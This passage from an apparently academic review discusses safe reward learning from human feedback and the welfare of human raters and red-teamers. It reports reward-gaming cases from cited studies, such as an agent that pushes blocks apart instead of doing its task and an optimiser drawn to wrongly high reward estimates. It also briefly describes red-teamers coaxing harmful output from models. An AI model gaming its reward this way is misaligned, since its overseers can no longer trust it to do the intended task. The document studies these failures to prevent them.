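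Like the worst-case filter settings that Cosner and colleagues studied, a guarantee can make a system too cautious. Even with the correct complexity figure, 30% of the runs in the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues never got started. A patient in that position would keep the settings they came in with. A guarantee can also take a long time to produce results. In the spinal cord trial, mapping the safe region took 300 to 400 trials, at least ten times as many as each wearer's training in the ROIAL study. Many people would rather put up with a few unpleasant gaits than ten weeks of sessions.

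For irreversible injury, the long route is better. It still protects the patient only if the danger increases gradually and something measures it, so a sudden danger such as a seizure calls for a fixed limit well below the level where it might begin. For pain that stops as soon as the current is off, a looser rule such as ROIAL's may be good enough if the patient knows what to expect and can end a trial at any time, and it will often find a comfortable setting sooner. A stimulator could use both, with hard limits on current and charge that no rating can override and a more permissive search for comfort within them.

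## Can people judge dangerous behaviour without being exposed to it?

A patient has to feel a stimulator setting before rating its comfort, so methods like SafeOpt can protect the patient only by never trying a dangerous setting. When people can judge behaviour by looking at it, a system can ask them about dangerous behaviour, as long as no machine carries it out. For example, people can tell that a car should stay on the road without sitting in it.

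The system then needs some behaviour to show people. A simulator can produce it, but engineers can write one only if they already know how the machine and its surroundings behave. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) had a program learn a simulator from recordings instead. Their method, ReQueST (for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), generates behaviour that never happened and asks people about it.

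### How ReQueST works

The program first collects recordings of the machine acting in its environment, without human feedback, and trains a model to predict what happens next. For example, given a picture of a car on a road and a steering command, the model predicts the next picture. The program feeds each prediction back into the model to generate a whole episode.

Next, a respondent watches generated episodes and labels each step good, neutral or unsafe. The program uses the labels to train four neural networks that estimate how likely each label is for any step. It averages their estimates and calculates

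reward = P(good) × R_good + P(neutral) × R_neutral + P(unsafe) × R_unsafe

Respondents identify what is unsafe, but the designers decide how much it counts by choosing the three R values in advance. Reddy and colleagues used 1, 0 and −10 for a navigation task, and 10, 0 and −1 for a car racing game. Suppose a step has a 20% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe. Its reward is −0.8 with the navigation values and 1.9 with the racing values, so the racing car would accept a risk that the navigating agent would avoid.

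The program keeps generating episodes and retraining the networks until the respondent is satisfied with what the networks have learned. The machine starts work only after that, using the model to look ahead and choose the actions with the highest predicted reward.

### Four reasons to ask about something

In each round, the program generates one episode for each of four objectives:

| The program looks for | Purpose | Result in the racing game |
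|---|---|---|
| High uncertainty | To settle disagreements between the networks | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| High predicted reward | To find bad behaviour that the networks wrongly approve | The car follows the road round a bend |
| Low predicted reward | To collect examples of unsafe behaviour | The car leaves the road as fast as possible |
| Novelty | To cover behaviour unlike anything labelled so far | The car stands still |

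The program measures uncertainty by how far the four networks' estimates are from their average, which gives the information gain from labelling a single step.

The high-reward queries catch errors that the machine would otherwise exploit. In the navigation task, the program started with a few demonstrations in which the agent moved up and to the right until it reached the goal. The networks then predicted high reward even further in that direction. The first high-reward queries were therefore about the upper right corner of the map, and the error disappeared once the respondent labelled those positions neutral.

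Low-reward queries are harder to justify in theory, since they cover behaviour the program already predicts to be bad. Reddy and colleagues include them because ordinary episodes contain few unsafe steps and the networks need more examples. When the researchers removed one objective at a time, removing the low-reward queries hurt performance most in the racing game. In the navigation task, only removing the uncertainty queries made a difference.

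### Keeping the behaviour believable

A program that can invent anything may produce images that satisfy an objective but make no sense to a person. ReQueST therefore adds a term for realism:

score = value of the objective + w × log P(episode)

Here P(episode) is the episode's probability under the learned model, and w is the weight on realism. Suppose one episode has an objective value of 5 and a log probability of −40, while another has 3 and −10. The program shows the first if w = 0, but the second if w = 0.1, because the scores are then 1 and 2.

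The best weight depended on the task. In the racing game, ReQueST did best when every step had to follow from the model's predictions. In the navigation task, a weight of zero worked best, as the researchers expected, because realistic training episodes would hardly ever reach the important danger.

### The navigation test

The agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square map and avoid a trap in the upper right. During training it started in the lower left corner, close to the goal. In the test it started in the opposite corner and had to get past the trap. A program that knew the map answered the questions in place of a person.

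ReQueST learned to classify all the unsafe positions as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods were limited to questions about positions the agent had visited in training. They recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents had a failure rate of 75%.

This is a wide gap, but the researchers designed the task so that the comparison methods would rarely encounter the trap. When the agent started the test from where it had started in training, ReQueST did no better than those methods and sometimes did worse. Another simple method, which queried random points anywhere on the map, also learned to classify positions, though it needed more queries. So most of ReQueST's advantage in this task came from being able to query places the agent had never been.

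The task was also too simple to test a learned simulator, because the researchers wrote the rules of movement themselves and each query was about a single jump from the starting point to another point on the map. Avoiding the trap didn't guarantee success. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, a post for the AI company DeepMind, Leike and Reddy (2019) report that no agent crashed, but their chart shows only about 60 to 80% reaching the goal.

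The racing game did use a learned simulator, again with simulated answers. ReQueST's highest score was near 1,700, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. However, the program learned the simulator from random driving, which in a real car would probably cause a crash before anyone had answered a question.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the machine may reach unsafe states at this stage. They argue that designers can reuse the simulator, so the risk is spread over many later tasks, and that the program could learn from safe demonstrations or recordings of past failures instead. Reuse is a reasonable answer if the unsafe states would only damage a few robots, but a poor one if making the first recordings could injure someone.

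### Real people in a three-dimensional arena

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with recordings and feedback from people. In their video game, an agent with a first-person view of an arena has to eat three apples. One apple is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge, which the researchers counted as an accident.

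Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying not to fall. These 160 person-hours produced about 15,000 episodes of up to 15 seconds, from which the program learned its simulator. The feedback took only another ten person-hours, with a single contractor working on each of two rounds. The contractor scored every moment of a short clip from −1 to 1 by drawing a curve below it, instead of choosing labels. The score rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to −1 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge.

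The first 500 clips showed random actions in the learned simulator. For the other 200, the program generated behaviour with a very high or very low predicted reward, so this study used only two of the four objectives.

Rahtz and colleagues compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Even in the best case, that agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were mistakes contractors made while recording the exploration. The researchers hadn't tried very hard to prevent these mistakes and think that incentives to be careful could bring the number close to zero.

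The ReQueST agent was safer but less competent. It ate two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

The researchers then discarded every recording that contained a fall, trained a new simulator and collected new feedback. The resulting agent was about as safe as the earlier one. This suggests that people can teach an agent to avoid an edge by marking the approach to it, which is important when accidents in the recordings are unacceptable.

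Some dangers arise without a gradual lead-up that people could label. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor. The situation is safe until the gripper opens, and then the cup breaks almost at once. They suggest recording the robot as it drops plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises.

In another version of the game, the distance between two red blocks set the agent's reward. The agent could get a high reward by pushing the blocks apart without eating anything, and the ordinary agent did this. Only the ReQueST agent could do the intended task, because people had scored contact with the blocks as unsafe. It still touched the blocks more often than it had fallen off the edge in the first version, since the smaller arenas left little room to get past them.

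### Where the learned simulator falls short

Rahtz and colleagues chose the settings of their reward model by running agents in the actual game and seeing which did best. The reported training accidents don't include falls during these trial runs, because they count only contractors' mistakes. The researchers point out that this method would not work for a real-world task, where every trial run could end in an accident. Ideally, they would have tested the agents inside the learned simulator, but it wasn't accurate enough and didn't stay coherent for long enough.

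The generated clips were also blurry, and apples sometimes shimmered in and out of view. The researchers told contractors to give a score of 0 if they couldn't tell what was happening, which was also the score for an ordinary view with no apples. A learned simulator is likely to be least reliable in situations that are rare in the recordings, and those may be rare because they are dangerous and people avoided them. If respondents give unclear clips of these situations a 0, the reward model learns that the situations are harmless. Letting people skip unclear clips would be safer.

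The system was also slow, needing about 15 minutes on 50 machines to control the agent for 15 seconds of play. Simulators have improved since, but they still need a lot of data. The 2026 paper *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* notes that V-JEPA 2, a leading model of this kind, learned from over a million hours of video and still needed further training on robot data.

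### Letting the respondent create the danger

DROPJ, the method in that paper, replaces ReQueST's search for informative episodes, which takes a lot of computing and keeps the respondent waiting between rounds. Instead, a person uses the arrow keys to drive inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, deliberately visiting unsafe places such as the grass beside the track. The program then cuts the drives into clips, pairs them at random and asks which clip in each pair the respondent prefers and why. In the experiments, generating clips this way took significantly less computing than other ways and could also improve the finished agent's driving.

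Having people demonstrate dangerous behaviour works because they already know where the dangers are. Drivers also control their own exposure, since they decide when to leave the road and how badly to crash. But people will demonstrate only the dangers they think of. ReQueST's high-reward queries can reveal mistakes that nobody expected, such as a learned reward function wrongly assigning high reward to the upper right corner of the map.

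DROPJ still needs suitable recordings. The paper recommends including past failures or harmless imitations of them, such as a vehicle that stops gently against foam barriers. For a cliff, it suggests treating positions close to the edge as unsafe, so that the recordings never have to show a car going over.

### Asking about recordings

A program can avoid blurry predictions by showing people only things that really happened. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes one such program, OPRL. It searches an archive of old recordings and shows the respondent two short segments, and the respondent picks the better one. OPRL then trains the agent from the same archive, without running the machine.

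The best version of the program chooses a pair by training several reward models and looking for disagreement between them. If a fraction p of the models score the first segment higher, the disagreement is p × (1 − p). With seven models, a four-to-three split gives 0.24, a six-to-one split gives 0.12 and full agreement gives 0.

After only 15 queries, the agent performed almost as well in a small simulated maze as it would have with the true reward, but 15 were not enough in a larger maze. Shin and colleagues then marked an area in the middle of the larger maze that the agent was supposed to avoid. After 25 actively chosen queries, the agent took a longer route to the goal and stayed out of the area.

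The agent can also learn behaviour that no single recording contains. One of the researchers taught it to circle a maze anticlockwise by answering queries about short segments from recordings of a robot moving between random points. In a pilot study, six other people taught it to do the same and to reach a goal in the larger maze. The best version of OPRL scored 122.6 on the goal task, compared with 134.6 for an agent trained on the true reward. Most of the other tests used simulated answers.

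High scores in such tests can be misleading. In one task with a simulated hopping robot, an agent trained on the true reward scored 1,152, while one trained with the same reward for all behaviour scored 1,193. When an archive contains mostly competent behaviour, an agent can do well by copying it, however people answered the questions. Shin and colleagues found that the reward clearly mattered in only five of the 17 standard tasks they checked.

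The main safety drawback is that people can be asked only about dangers that somebody or something has already been through. In the maze, "unsafe" was just a label for part of the floor, so the recorded paths could cross it freely. Recordings of real accidents are rarer, and some of the worst accidents may never have been recorded.

### When the recordings run out

In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) combine recordings with generated behaviour. Their intended application is medicine, where a wrong dose can kill. Clinicians would compare courses of treatment, and no patient would receive a treatment just so that clinicians could judge it.

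Their analysis of queries about recorded behaviour shows how the recordings limit what people can teach. Leaving out slowly changing terms, the gap between the learned behaviour and the best possible behaviour is at most

A / √(number of recorded steps) + B / √(number of queries)

A is larger when the recordings cover the best behaviour poorly. Asking four times as many questions halves the second part but doesn't change the first. Under this bound, extra answers from clinicians can't make up for an archive with few examples of good treatment.

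Their own algorithm, Sim-OPRL, learns a simulator from the archive and asks about episodes the simulator generates. It subtracts two penalties from the predicted reward, one for uncertainty about the reward and one for uncertainty about what would happen, to keep the agent away from situations the simulator can't predict well. Suppose one treatment plan has a predicted reward of 8 and penalties of 1 and 4, while another has a predicted reward of 6 and penalties of 1 and 1. The totals are 3 and 4, so the algorithm chooses the second plan, which is closer to what doctors have done before.

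Sim-OPRL also chooses its queries to find the best course of action rather than to map the whole reward function, which should spare respondents many of the worst scenes. ReQueST's low-reward queries expose respondents to more of them.

### What the viewer still goes through

ReQueST's low-reward objective makes the program look for the worst behaviour it can generate and show it to a person. In a racing game, that might be a car driving on the grass, which is not upsetting to watch. If the simulator had learned from city traffic, it could be a car hitting a pedestrian, and the realism term would favour a convincing version. The simulated crash would cause no physical harm, but the respondent would still have to watch it, much as people who rate text and images have to look at the material they are judging.

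In the racing game, dropping the low-reward queries reduced performance more than dropping any other kind. A better compromise may be to show the approach to an accident and stop before the impact. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors gave the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge, so they didn't need to see it fall. ReQueST's uncertainty queries also tend to be near the boundary of the unsafe region, where a near miss can be more informative than an accident.

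Even harmless clips can be unpleasant to watch in large numbers. Rahtz and colleagues describe the work as extremely monotonous. During one round of feedback, contractors reported mild motion sickness because of a delay in the interface. The researchers recommend good pay, frequent breaks and spreading the work over more people.

A more basic limit applies to exoskeletons and stimulators, because a video of someone walking can show a stumble or a badly bent knee, but not whether a strap hurts or the wearer feels about to fall. The simulator would also have to predict how the wearer's body reacts, but recordings of people walking safely contain little evidence about how a particular person loses their balance.

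Hypothetical queries could still replace some of the physical trials. A physiotherapist could watch generated gaits and reject those that look dangerous before the wearer tries any. The wearer would then try only the remaining gaits, with a rule like ROIAL's to steer away from the uncomfortable ones. This would make a fall less likely, but the wearer would still have to try some gaits to find out that they are painful.

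## How can the people who rate language-model outputs be protected?

An abusive answer, unlike a video of a dangerous gait, can harm the person who judges it. Companies can reduce the harm by changing what raters see, limiting how often they see it, letting them refuse, or having a model do some of the judging. A newer proposal restricts the models whose answers raters see during training.

### What raters and testers see

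Some raters compare two answers to the same prompt, while others label single answers as harmful or as breaking a policy. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe two ways comparison work could cause strain. Some prompts are about self-harm, abuse or violence. Raters may also move between tasks, so someone who labelled violent content last week may still be strained while comparing answers this week. Outsiders can rarely check whether this happens, because companies seldom publish who did which tasks.

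In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) describe how a red-teamer plays a malicious user, gets the model to produce something harmful, records how harmful it was and starts again. To find out whether a model will write racist content, a tester may have to adopt the coded language of white supremacists. Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part in this way can cause guilt, in addition to the distress of reading the output. They cite a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was not real. The participants still showed physical signs of stress, though fewer when the learner communicated only by text. The experiment was too short to show lasting harm, but it suggests that testers aren't fully protected by knowing that they are only talking to a model.

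Rating outputs overlaps with red-teaming. In SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, a former rater writes that ordinary rating work included trying to make a model break its own rules on offensive content.

Some raters aren't warned that they may see distressing content. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a blog post, quotes the newspaper's interview with a woman who rates Google's AI products for a contractor. She said that nobody had warned her or asked her to sign a consent form, and that neither her job title nor the description mentioned content moderation. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and said she had panic attacks and got no mental health support from her employer. One person's account can't show how common this is, but *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) also reports that crowdworkers often get little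 or no warning before such tasks.

### How much harm the work does

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on the people who compare model outputs. The best recent figures come from content moderators, who review posts on online platforms.

Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company for *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. They found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4% and low wellbeing in 28.8%. Pendse and colleagues cite a far higher figure, 93.1% of 188 moderators, but it is hard to reconcile with the 34.6% that Spence and DeMarco report from earlier research, so the lower figures are safer to use.

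Moderators who encountered distressing content every day were more distressed than those who encountered it less frequently. On a scale from 0 to 40, they scored about 4.5 points above those who encountered it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points above those who encountered it even less often. Symptoms of secondary trauma, which people can develop from exposure to other people's suffering, followed the same pattern.

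The survey doesn't prove that the content caused the distress. It took place at a single time and asked about content that the moderators themselves found distressing, so someone already struggling might have reported more of it. It also had no comparison group from another job. Of the 89 moderators who had previously worked in customer support, half said the move had improved their wellbeing.

Moderation also differs from rating model outputs. About a third of these moderators had seen child sexual abuse material, and moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds to decide. A rater may see milder material but spend ten minutes on it.

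Red-teamers have told interviewers and the press about nightmares, intrusive thoughts and persistent guilt, according to Pendse and colleagues. But Anthropic measured its red-teamers' wellbeing in one study and found that they felt positive about their tasks. Larger samples are hard to find. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) set out to cover moderation, data labelling and red-teaming together in *AURA*, but only nine of the 67 people in their 2023 survey did any red-teaming.

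Raters' distress could also affect the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain may prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose one comparison in five comes from a strained rater, and strain makes that rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. Two equally good answers would then split 53 to 47 instead of 50 to 50. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and training can enlarge it. If the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour has a weight of 0.1, the shift makes the odds of the comforting answer about 3.3 times as high as in the original model. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet shown the effect in real preference data.

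### Consent and warnings

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) shows what consent can look like. The researchers told participants that they would label potentially offensive social media posts, paid them more than the platform's minimum and let them withdraw at any point. They also asked about participants' experiences of marginalisation, and several disclosed discrimination, religious hostility or insecure immigration status. Someone who agrees to read hateful posts may not expect the task to bring up their own life. The researchers consider this emotional labour a burden on workers, but they did not test whether consent reduced it.

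A company could ask for consent topic by topic, so that a rater could accept violence, say, but decline anything about suicide. It would then have to sort the material before anyone saw it. It would need to sort the answers as well as the prompts, because a model can give an abusive answer to a harmless question.

Warnings are easy to give, but the evidence that they help is poor. Sanson and colleagues ran six experiments in which students read passages or watched film clips with or without a warning. According to *The use of trigger warnings on social media*, the warnings were neither meaningfully helpful nor harmful. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes a study in which 123 undergraduates read about a physical and sexual assault after a positive, negative or neutral warning. The type of warning made no difference to their distress, which was lower two days later.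 Since every student received a warning, that study can't show whether a warning is better than none. Students who read one passage are also in a very different position from raters who read such passages for months.

A warning may still help someone decide not to look. In *Students’ Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would make them avoid the material, while 60% expected to dread it more. These are predictions rather than observed effects, but they suggest that warning raters who can't skip the material could just make them dread it more.

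### Skipping, limits and support

*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends clear ways to opt out, limits on daily exposure, mental health resources and sharing difficult tasks across a team. It offers no evidence that these measures work. The case for opting out is fairly strong even without an experiment, because a rater who skips an answer doesn't read the rest of it.

If a company pays raters per completed answer or monitors their speed, they lose money or standing when they skip an item. Paying for skipped items would remove that pressure. It would also give some raters a reason to skip ordinary work, but the company could watch for that without asking anyone to justify an individual skip.

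The moderator survey gives some support for limits on exposure. Suppose one rater handles disturbing content every workday, and a company then splits that work among five people, so that each handles it one day a week. If exposure caused the differences in the survey, the first rater's distress would fall by about 4.5 points, and the other four raters' distress would rise by about 0.2 points each. Sharing the work exposes more people, but on these figures it would do much less harm in total.

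Evidence for counselling and similar support is mixed. Moderators who used their company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but their general distress was not significantly lower. Those who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed. The worry may have made things worse, or people in distress may have had more to keep private. Either way, a company that wants raters to use a counsellor has good reason to ensure that their employer can't find out what they say.

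Companies' written policies include some protections. Pendse and colleagues note that OpenAI mentions mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in its account of its external red-teaming. Google sets minimum wellness standards for suppliers whose workers do what it calls sensitive content moderation, which means reviewing graphic, violent, sexual or egregious content. A rater who reads the same material could easily be left out if her job description doesn't mention moderation.

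### Filtering answers before people see them

Researchers have tried to make images and video less disturbing by blurring them, removing the colour, hiding faces or muting the sound. Some have had moderators play Tetris immediately after viewing the material. Zhang and colleagues point out that these studies mostly concern images and video. Blurring often leaves a photograph clear enough for a rater to judge, but it makes text unreadable.

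For text, the obvious tool is a classifier that scores every answer and withholds the worst. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, 500 of them disturbing. A classifier that catches 90% of the disturbing answers and wrongly removes 2% of the others would withhold 640. Raters would see the other 9,360, of which 50 would be disturbing, so the share of disturbing answers would fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

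For most raters that would be a large improvement. But the remaining 50 are the ones the classifier missed, and they may include unusual or coded abuse that a company particularly needs people to judge. Somebody also has to label the examples used to train the classifier. Unless someone checks a sample of the withheld answers, the company can't tell how many harmless ones it is discarding.

### Letting a model do the judging

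A company can avoid more of the exposure by having a model label the harmful answers. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model answered provocative prompts, criticised each answer using a written principle and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. People still compared answers for helpfulness. People had also written many of the provocative prompts during earlier red-teaming, so the method protected raters more than testers.

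Later company documents describe similar substitutions. In its system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic lists Constitutional AI alongside human feedback among its training methods. In December 2024, OpenAI researchers described deliberative alignment. They trained reasoning models on the text of OpenAI's safety rules and had a second model with access to the rules score the answers. The training needed no human-written answers.

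People still have to read some harmful answers, because someone must compare the judging model's decisions with human ones, especially for new kinds of abuse and for languages the model handles badly. *Locating Risk* (2025) observes that as companies automate routine labelling, the remaining human work becomes more complex and sensitive. Total exposure could therefore fall while the job gets harder for the people who still do it, which would make limits on their daily exposure more important.

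### Restricting the models that people rate

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the models that write the answers, rather than filtering answers already written. Their method, ZO-LBPG (zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient), extends safe exploration, which SafeOpt uses for stimulator settings, to language models. Every version of the model whose answers go to evaluators must be harmless enough on average, even if it exists only for a single comparison.

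This type of training often uses temporary versions of the model. ZO-LBPG, which has no separate reward model, makes many copies of the current model, each changed slightly in a random direction. Evaluators compare the copies' answers with the current model's for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the program combines the results to estimate which changes are improvements. A copy can be over the limit even if the current model isn't.

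Before these comparisons, evaluators judge whether individual answers from the current model are harmless. The program converts their judgements into scores using a formula like the one for preferences. If 70% of evaluators call an answer harmless, its estimated score is log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, above the threshold. The average score over many answers is the model's safety margin, and a negative margin means the model violates the constraint.

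The program then tries to increase

helpfulness + η × log(margin)

The second term is the barrier. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so no gain in helpfulness can make up for reaching the limit. To compute each update, the program multiplies the effect on harmlessness by η / margin, so the barrier pushes the model back harder as it nears the limit. With η = 0.05, the value in both experiments, this weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5, 1 at 0.05 and 5 at 0.01.

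An overestimated margin would make this push too weak, so the program uses a deliberately low estimate. In the language-model experiment, it subtracted 2.86 standard errors from the estimated margin. If the estimated margin is 0.30 and the standard error is 0.05, the program uses 0.157 instead, which raises the barrier's weight from 0.17 to 0.32.

A strong push in the right direction could still fail if the program took too large a step. The longest step it may take is

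m / (√(K × m) + 2 × s)

Here m is the pessimistic margin, s is an upper estimate of how quickly the margin changes in the chosen direction, and K limits how quickly that rate can change. With m = 0.157, K = 1 and s = 0.4, the longest allowed step is about 0.13. The margin could then fall by 0.4 × 0.13 because of its current slope and by a further 0.13² / 2 because that slope can change. The total is about 0.06, less than half of 0.157. For any values of m, K and s, the formula ensures that one update cannot reduce the pessimistic margin by more than half. A second rule can shorten the step further to ensure that the overall objective improves. The altered copies also stay closer to the current model when its margin is small.

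### What has to be true

The starting model must already meet every constraint with a margin. Chen and colleagues suggest using a model fine-tuned on good examples, which is reasonable for mild constraints but harder to arrange for strict ones.

Raters' answers must also follow a known curve that relates the score to the probability of each answer, but real raters disagree for reasons other than noise. If 70% call a joke harmless and the other 30% object because they belong to the group it insults, the program would still record a comfortably safe score of 0.85.

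The remaining assumptions are about the model. Small changes in its parameters must have limited effects on harmlessness, and the program must be given that limit, much as SafeOpt requires a bound on how quickly safety can change. Near the boundary, some parameter change must always improve the margin on every constraint close to being violated. The barrier cannot work if two constraints conflict so badly that meeting one means breaking the other.

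### Two experiments with simulated evaluators

Chen and colleagues compared ZO-LBPG with an earlier method, ZPGPD-HF, which raises a penalty while the model is breaking a constraint and lowers it afterwards. This keeps the model within the limits on average, but the model repeatedly crosses them.

The first experiment used an artificial problem with six situations, three actions in each and three harmlessness constraints. The researchers ran each method ten times for 2,000 rounds, with either 64 or 8 simulated evaluators per question. The last column shows what share of the possible improvement in helpfulness each method achieved, calculated from the published scores.

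| Method | Evaluators per question | Versions that broke a constraint | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 64 | 0% | 60% |
| ZPGPD-HF | 64 | 66.6% | 94% |
| ZO-LBPG | 8 | 0% | 35% |
| ZPGPD-HF | 8 | 68.9% | 87% |

None of ZO-LBPG's altered copies broke a constraint either. Staying within the constraints made the result much less helpful, especially with few evaluators, because noisier answers lower the pessimistic estimates and shorten the steps.

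The second experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and trained only eight parameters in an added component. Two other models scored the answers from 0 to 5 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and the researchers used these scores to simulate 256 evaluators for every question. They ran each method three times for 300 rounds.

ZO-LBPG raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, and none of its versions had a negative estimated margin. ZPGPD-HF reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its versions had negative estimated margins. Its acceptable versions still averaged 2.86, so a company that cared only about the finished model could use ZPGPD-HF and keep one of them. But evaluators would then see answers from many versions that were over the limit.

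The lowest estimated margin for ZO-LBPG was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so the true margin of that version may have been negative. This isn't alarming, because the margin settled near 0.17, and the lowest of several hundred estimates with that much noise should be close to zero. The check on the altered copies was weaker, because in this experiment it tested only whether the copies in each round were acceptable on average, which could hide a few that were not.

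Neither experiment had the theory's guarantee. The theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − T × δ that every version is safe, where T is the number of rounds and δ is the accepted chance of a bad estimate in each. With 2,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, that is 1 − 100, or −99. For the language model, it is 1 − 30, or −29. Both bounds are negative, so they guarantee nothing. The zeros in the results are encouraging observations. To guarantee a 95% chance of safety over 300 rounds, the researchers would have needed a δ of about 0.00017, which would have widened the error margins and probably made the model less helpful.

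### What the guarantee gives a rater

Even with a valid guarantee, a rater could open a horrifying answer, because the constraint applies to a model's average safety score. The threshold for the language model was 2.25 out of 5. A model would pass with an average of 2.4 if 60% of its answers scored 4 and the other 40% scored 0, the most harmful score on the scale.

Average harmlessness also fell during the experiment, from roughly 3.1 to 2.4, so raters in the last rounds would have seen more harmful answers than raters in the first. The starting model had a margin of about 0.89, and ZO-LBPG used most of it to increase helpfulness. The constraint stops this decline at a chosen level, but it doesn't keep the answers as mild as they were at the start.

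Someone who rates only answers about suicide could be worse off still, since the average covers all the prompts. A designer could add a separate constraint for each topic, but each one makes the theory much weaker. Under the most favourable values, the smallest margin it guarantees is about 0.08 × η with one constraint and about 0.00001 × η with three. A user's description of abuse can also upset a rater even if the model answers it perfectly, and restricting the model doesn't change what the user wrote. Red-teamers gain little too, because their job is to draw out the answers that the average conceals.

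The language-model experiment also required a very large number of judgements. Each round needed 1,024 × 256 judgements of single answers and 2 × 512 × 256 comparisons. Over 300 rounds, simulated evaluators gave about 157 million responses to train eight parameters. At ten seconds per response, people would need about 437,000 hours, or about 210 years of full-time work. In practice, a model would have to give nearly all of those responses, which would spare human raters far more than the constraint does.

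## What does the learned reward get wrong where nobody was asked?

Every method that spares respondents leaves some behaviour that nobody has judged, or that one person tried and judged only once. The program still estimates a reward for that behaviour. An estimate that is too low can deprive people of an option they would have liked, and one that is too high can lead the finished system to choose something dreadful.

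### A good gait can stay excluded

Suppose the threshold is 0 and a wearer mistakenly labels a comfortable gait "very bad". Its estimated reward falls to −0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. At λ = 0.45, the score in ROIAL's exclusion rule is −0.3 + 0.45 × 0.5 = −0.075. This is below the threshold, so the program stops proposing the gait and gets no more direct evidence that could correct the mistake. At λ = 1, the score is 0.2, so the wearer can try the gait again. But a correct label would have produced the same estimate, which gives the gait a 73% chance of being very bad. A designer who chooses λ = 1 therefore also accepts many trials of gaits that really are very bad.

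If the label noise is 0.5, ROIAL's formula implies that a wearer will mistakenly call a gait with a true reward of 1 "very bad" about 12% of the time.

The opposite mistake, overrating a very bad gait, tends to correct itself because the program may propose that gait, and the wearer's label then lowers the estimate. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a paper on assistants that offer help unprompted, calls this imbalance selective feedback. The person can reject a poor suggestion, but an assistant that stays silent can't find out whether the person needed help.

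Labels on similar gaits may still lead the program to propose the excluded gait again, because the Gaussian process links their rewards. Suppose a similar gait is available, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The wearer calls it "good", which raises its mean to 0.6 and lowers its standard deviation to 0.4. If the two rewards have a correlation of 0.6, the excluded gait's mean rises to 0 and its standard deviation falls to about 0.45. This gives it a score of 0.2, so the program can propose it again. With a correlation of only 0.1, the score rises to about −0.03 and the gait stays excluded.

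This depends on a similar gait being available, and the mistaken label may have excluded the most similar ones too. Lukewarm answers about nearby gaits can also strengthen the exclusion. If they leave the mean at −0.3 but reduce the standard deviation to 0.3, the score at λ = 0.45 falls to −0.165. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, the exclusion rule did not reduce average accuracy, but one person could lose their favourite gait without noticeably changing the average.

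### High scores where nobody has been

A model's predictions for untested behaviour depend on its form. Far from any answers, a Gaussian process returns to its starting guess, which is 0 in ROIAL, however bad the behaviour is. A linear model continues the trend it has found. Suppose passengers compare drives in which the car stays 5 to 20 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and they prefer the shorter gaps because the journey is quicker. A linear model could learn that each metre less adds 0.1 to the reward, and would then predict that the best gap is zero. No answer contradicts this because, for safety, the designers never showed anyone a gap below 5 metres.

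An optimiser makes such errors more harmful because it picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose the best tested gait has a reward of 2, which the model estimates accurately. Suppose also that 200 untested gaits all have a true reward of −1, and that the model's estimates for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.5. Each untested gait has only a 2.3% chance of an estimate above 2, but the chance that at least one does is 99%, so the system would almost certainly choose a bad gait. In a real model, similar gaits have similar errors, which makes this less likely but doesn't remove the problem.

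When a program excludes a region because of people's labels, those labels also lower its reward estimates there, which gives some protection. A region that designers exclude in advance has no such labels. The lack of labels explains why the standard models trained only on lawful drives came to favour unlawful ones, and why ReQueST's comparison methods failed at a trap that people had never been asked about.

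### When the boundary moves

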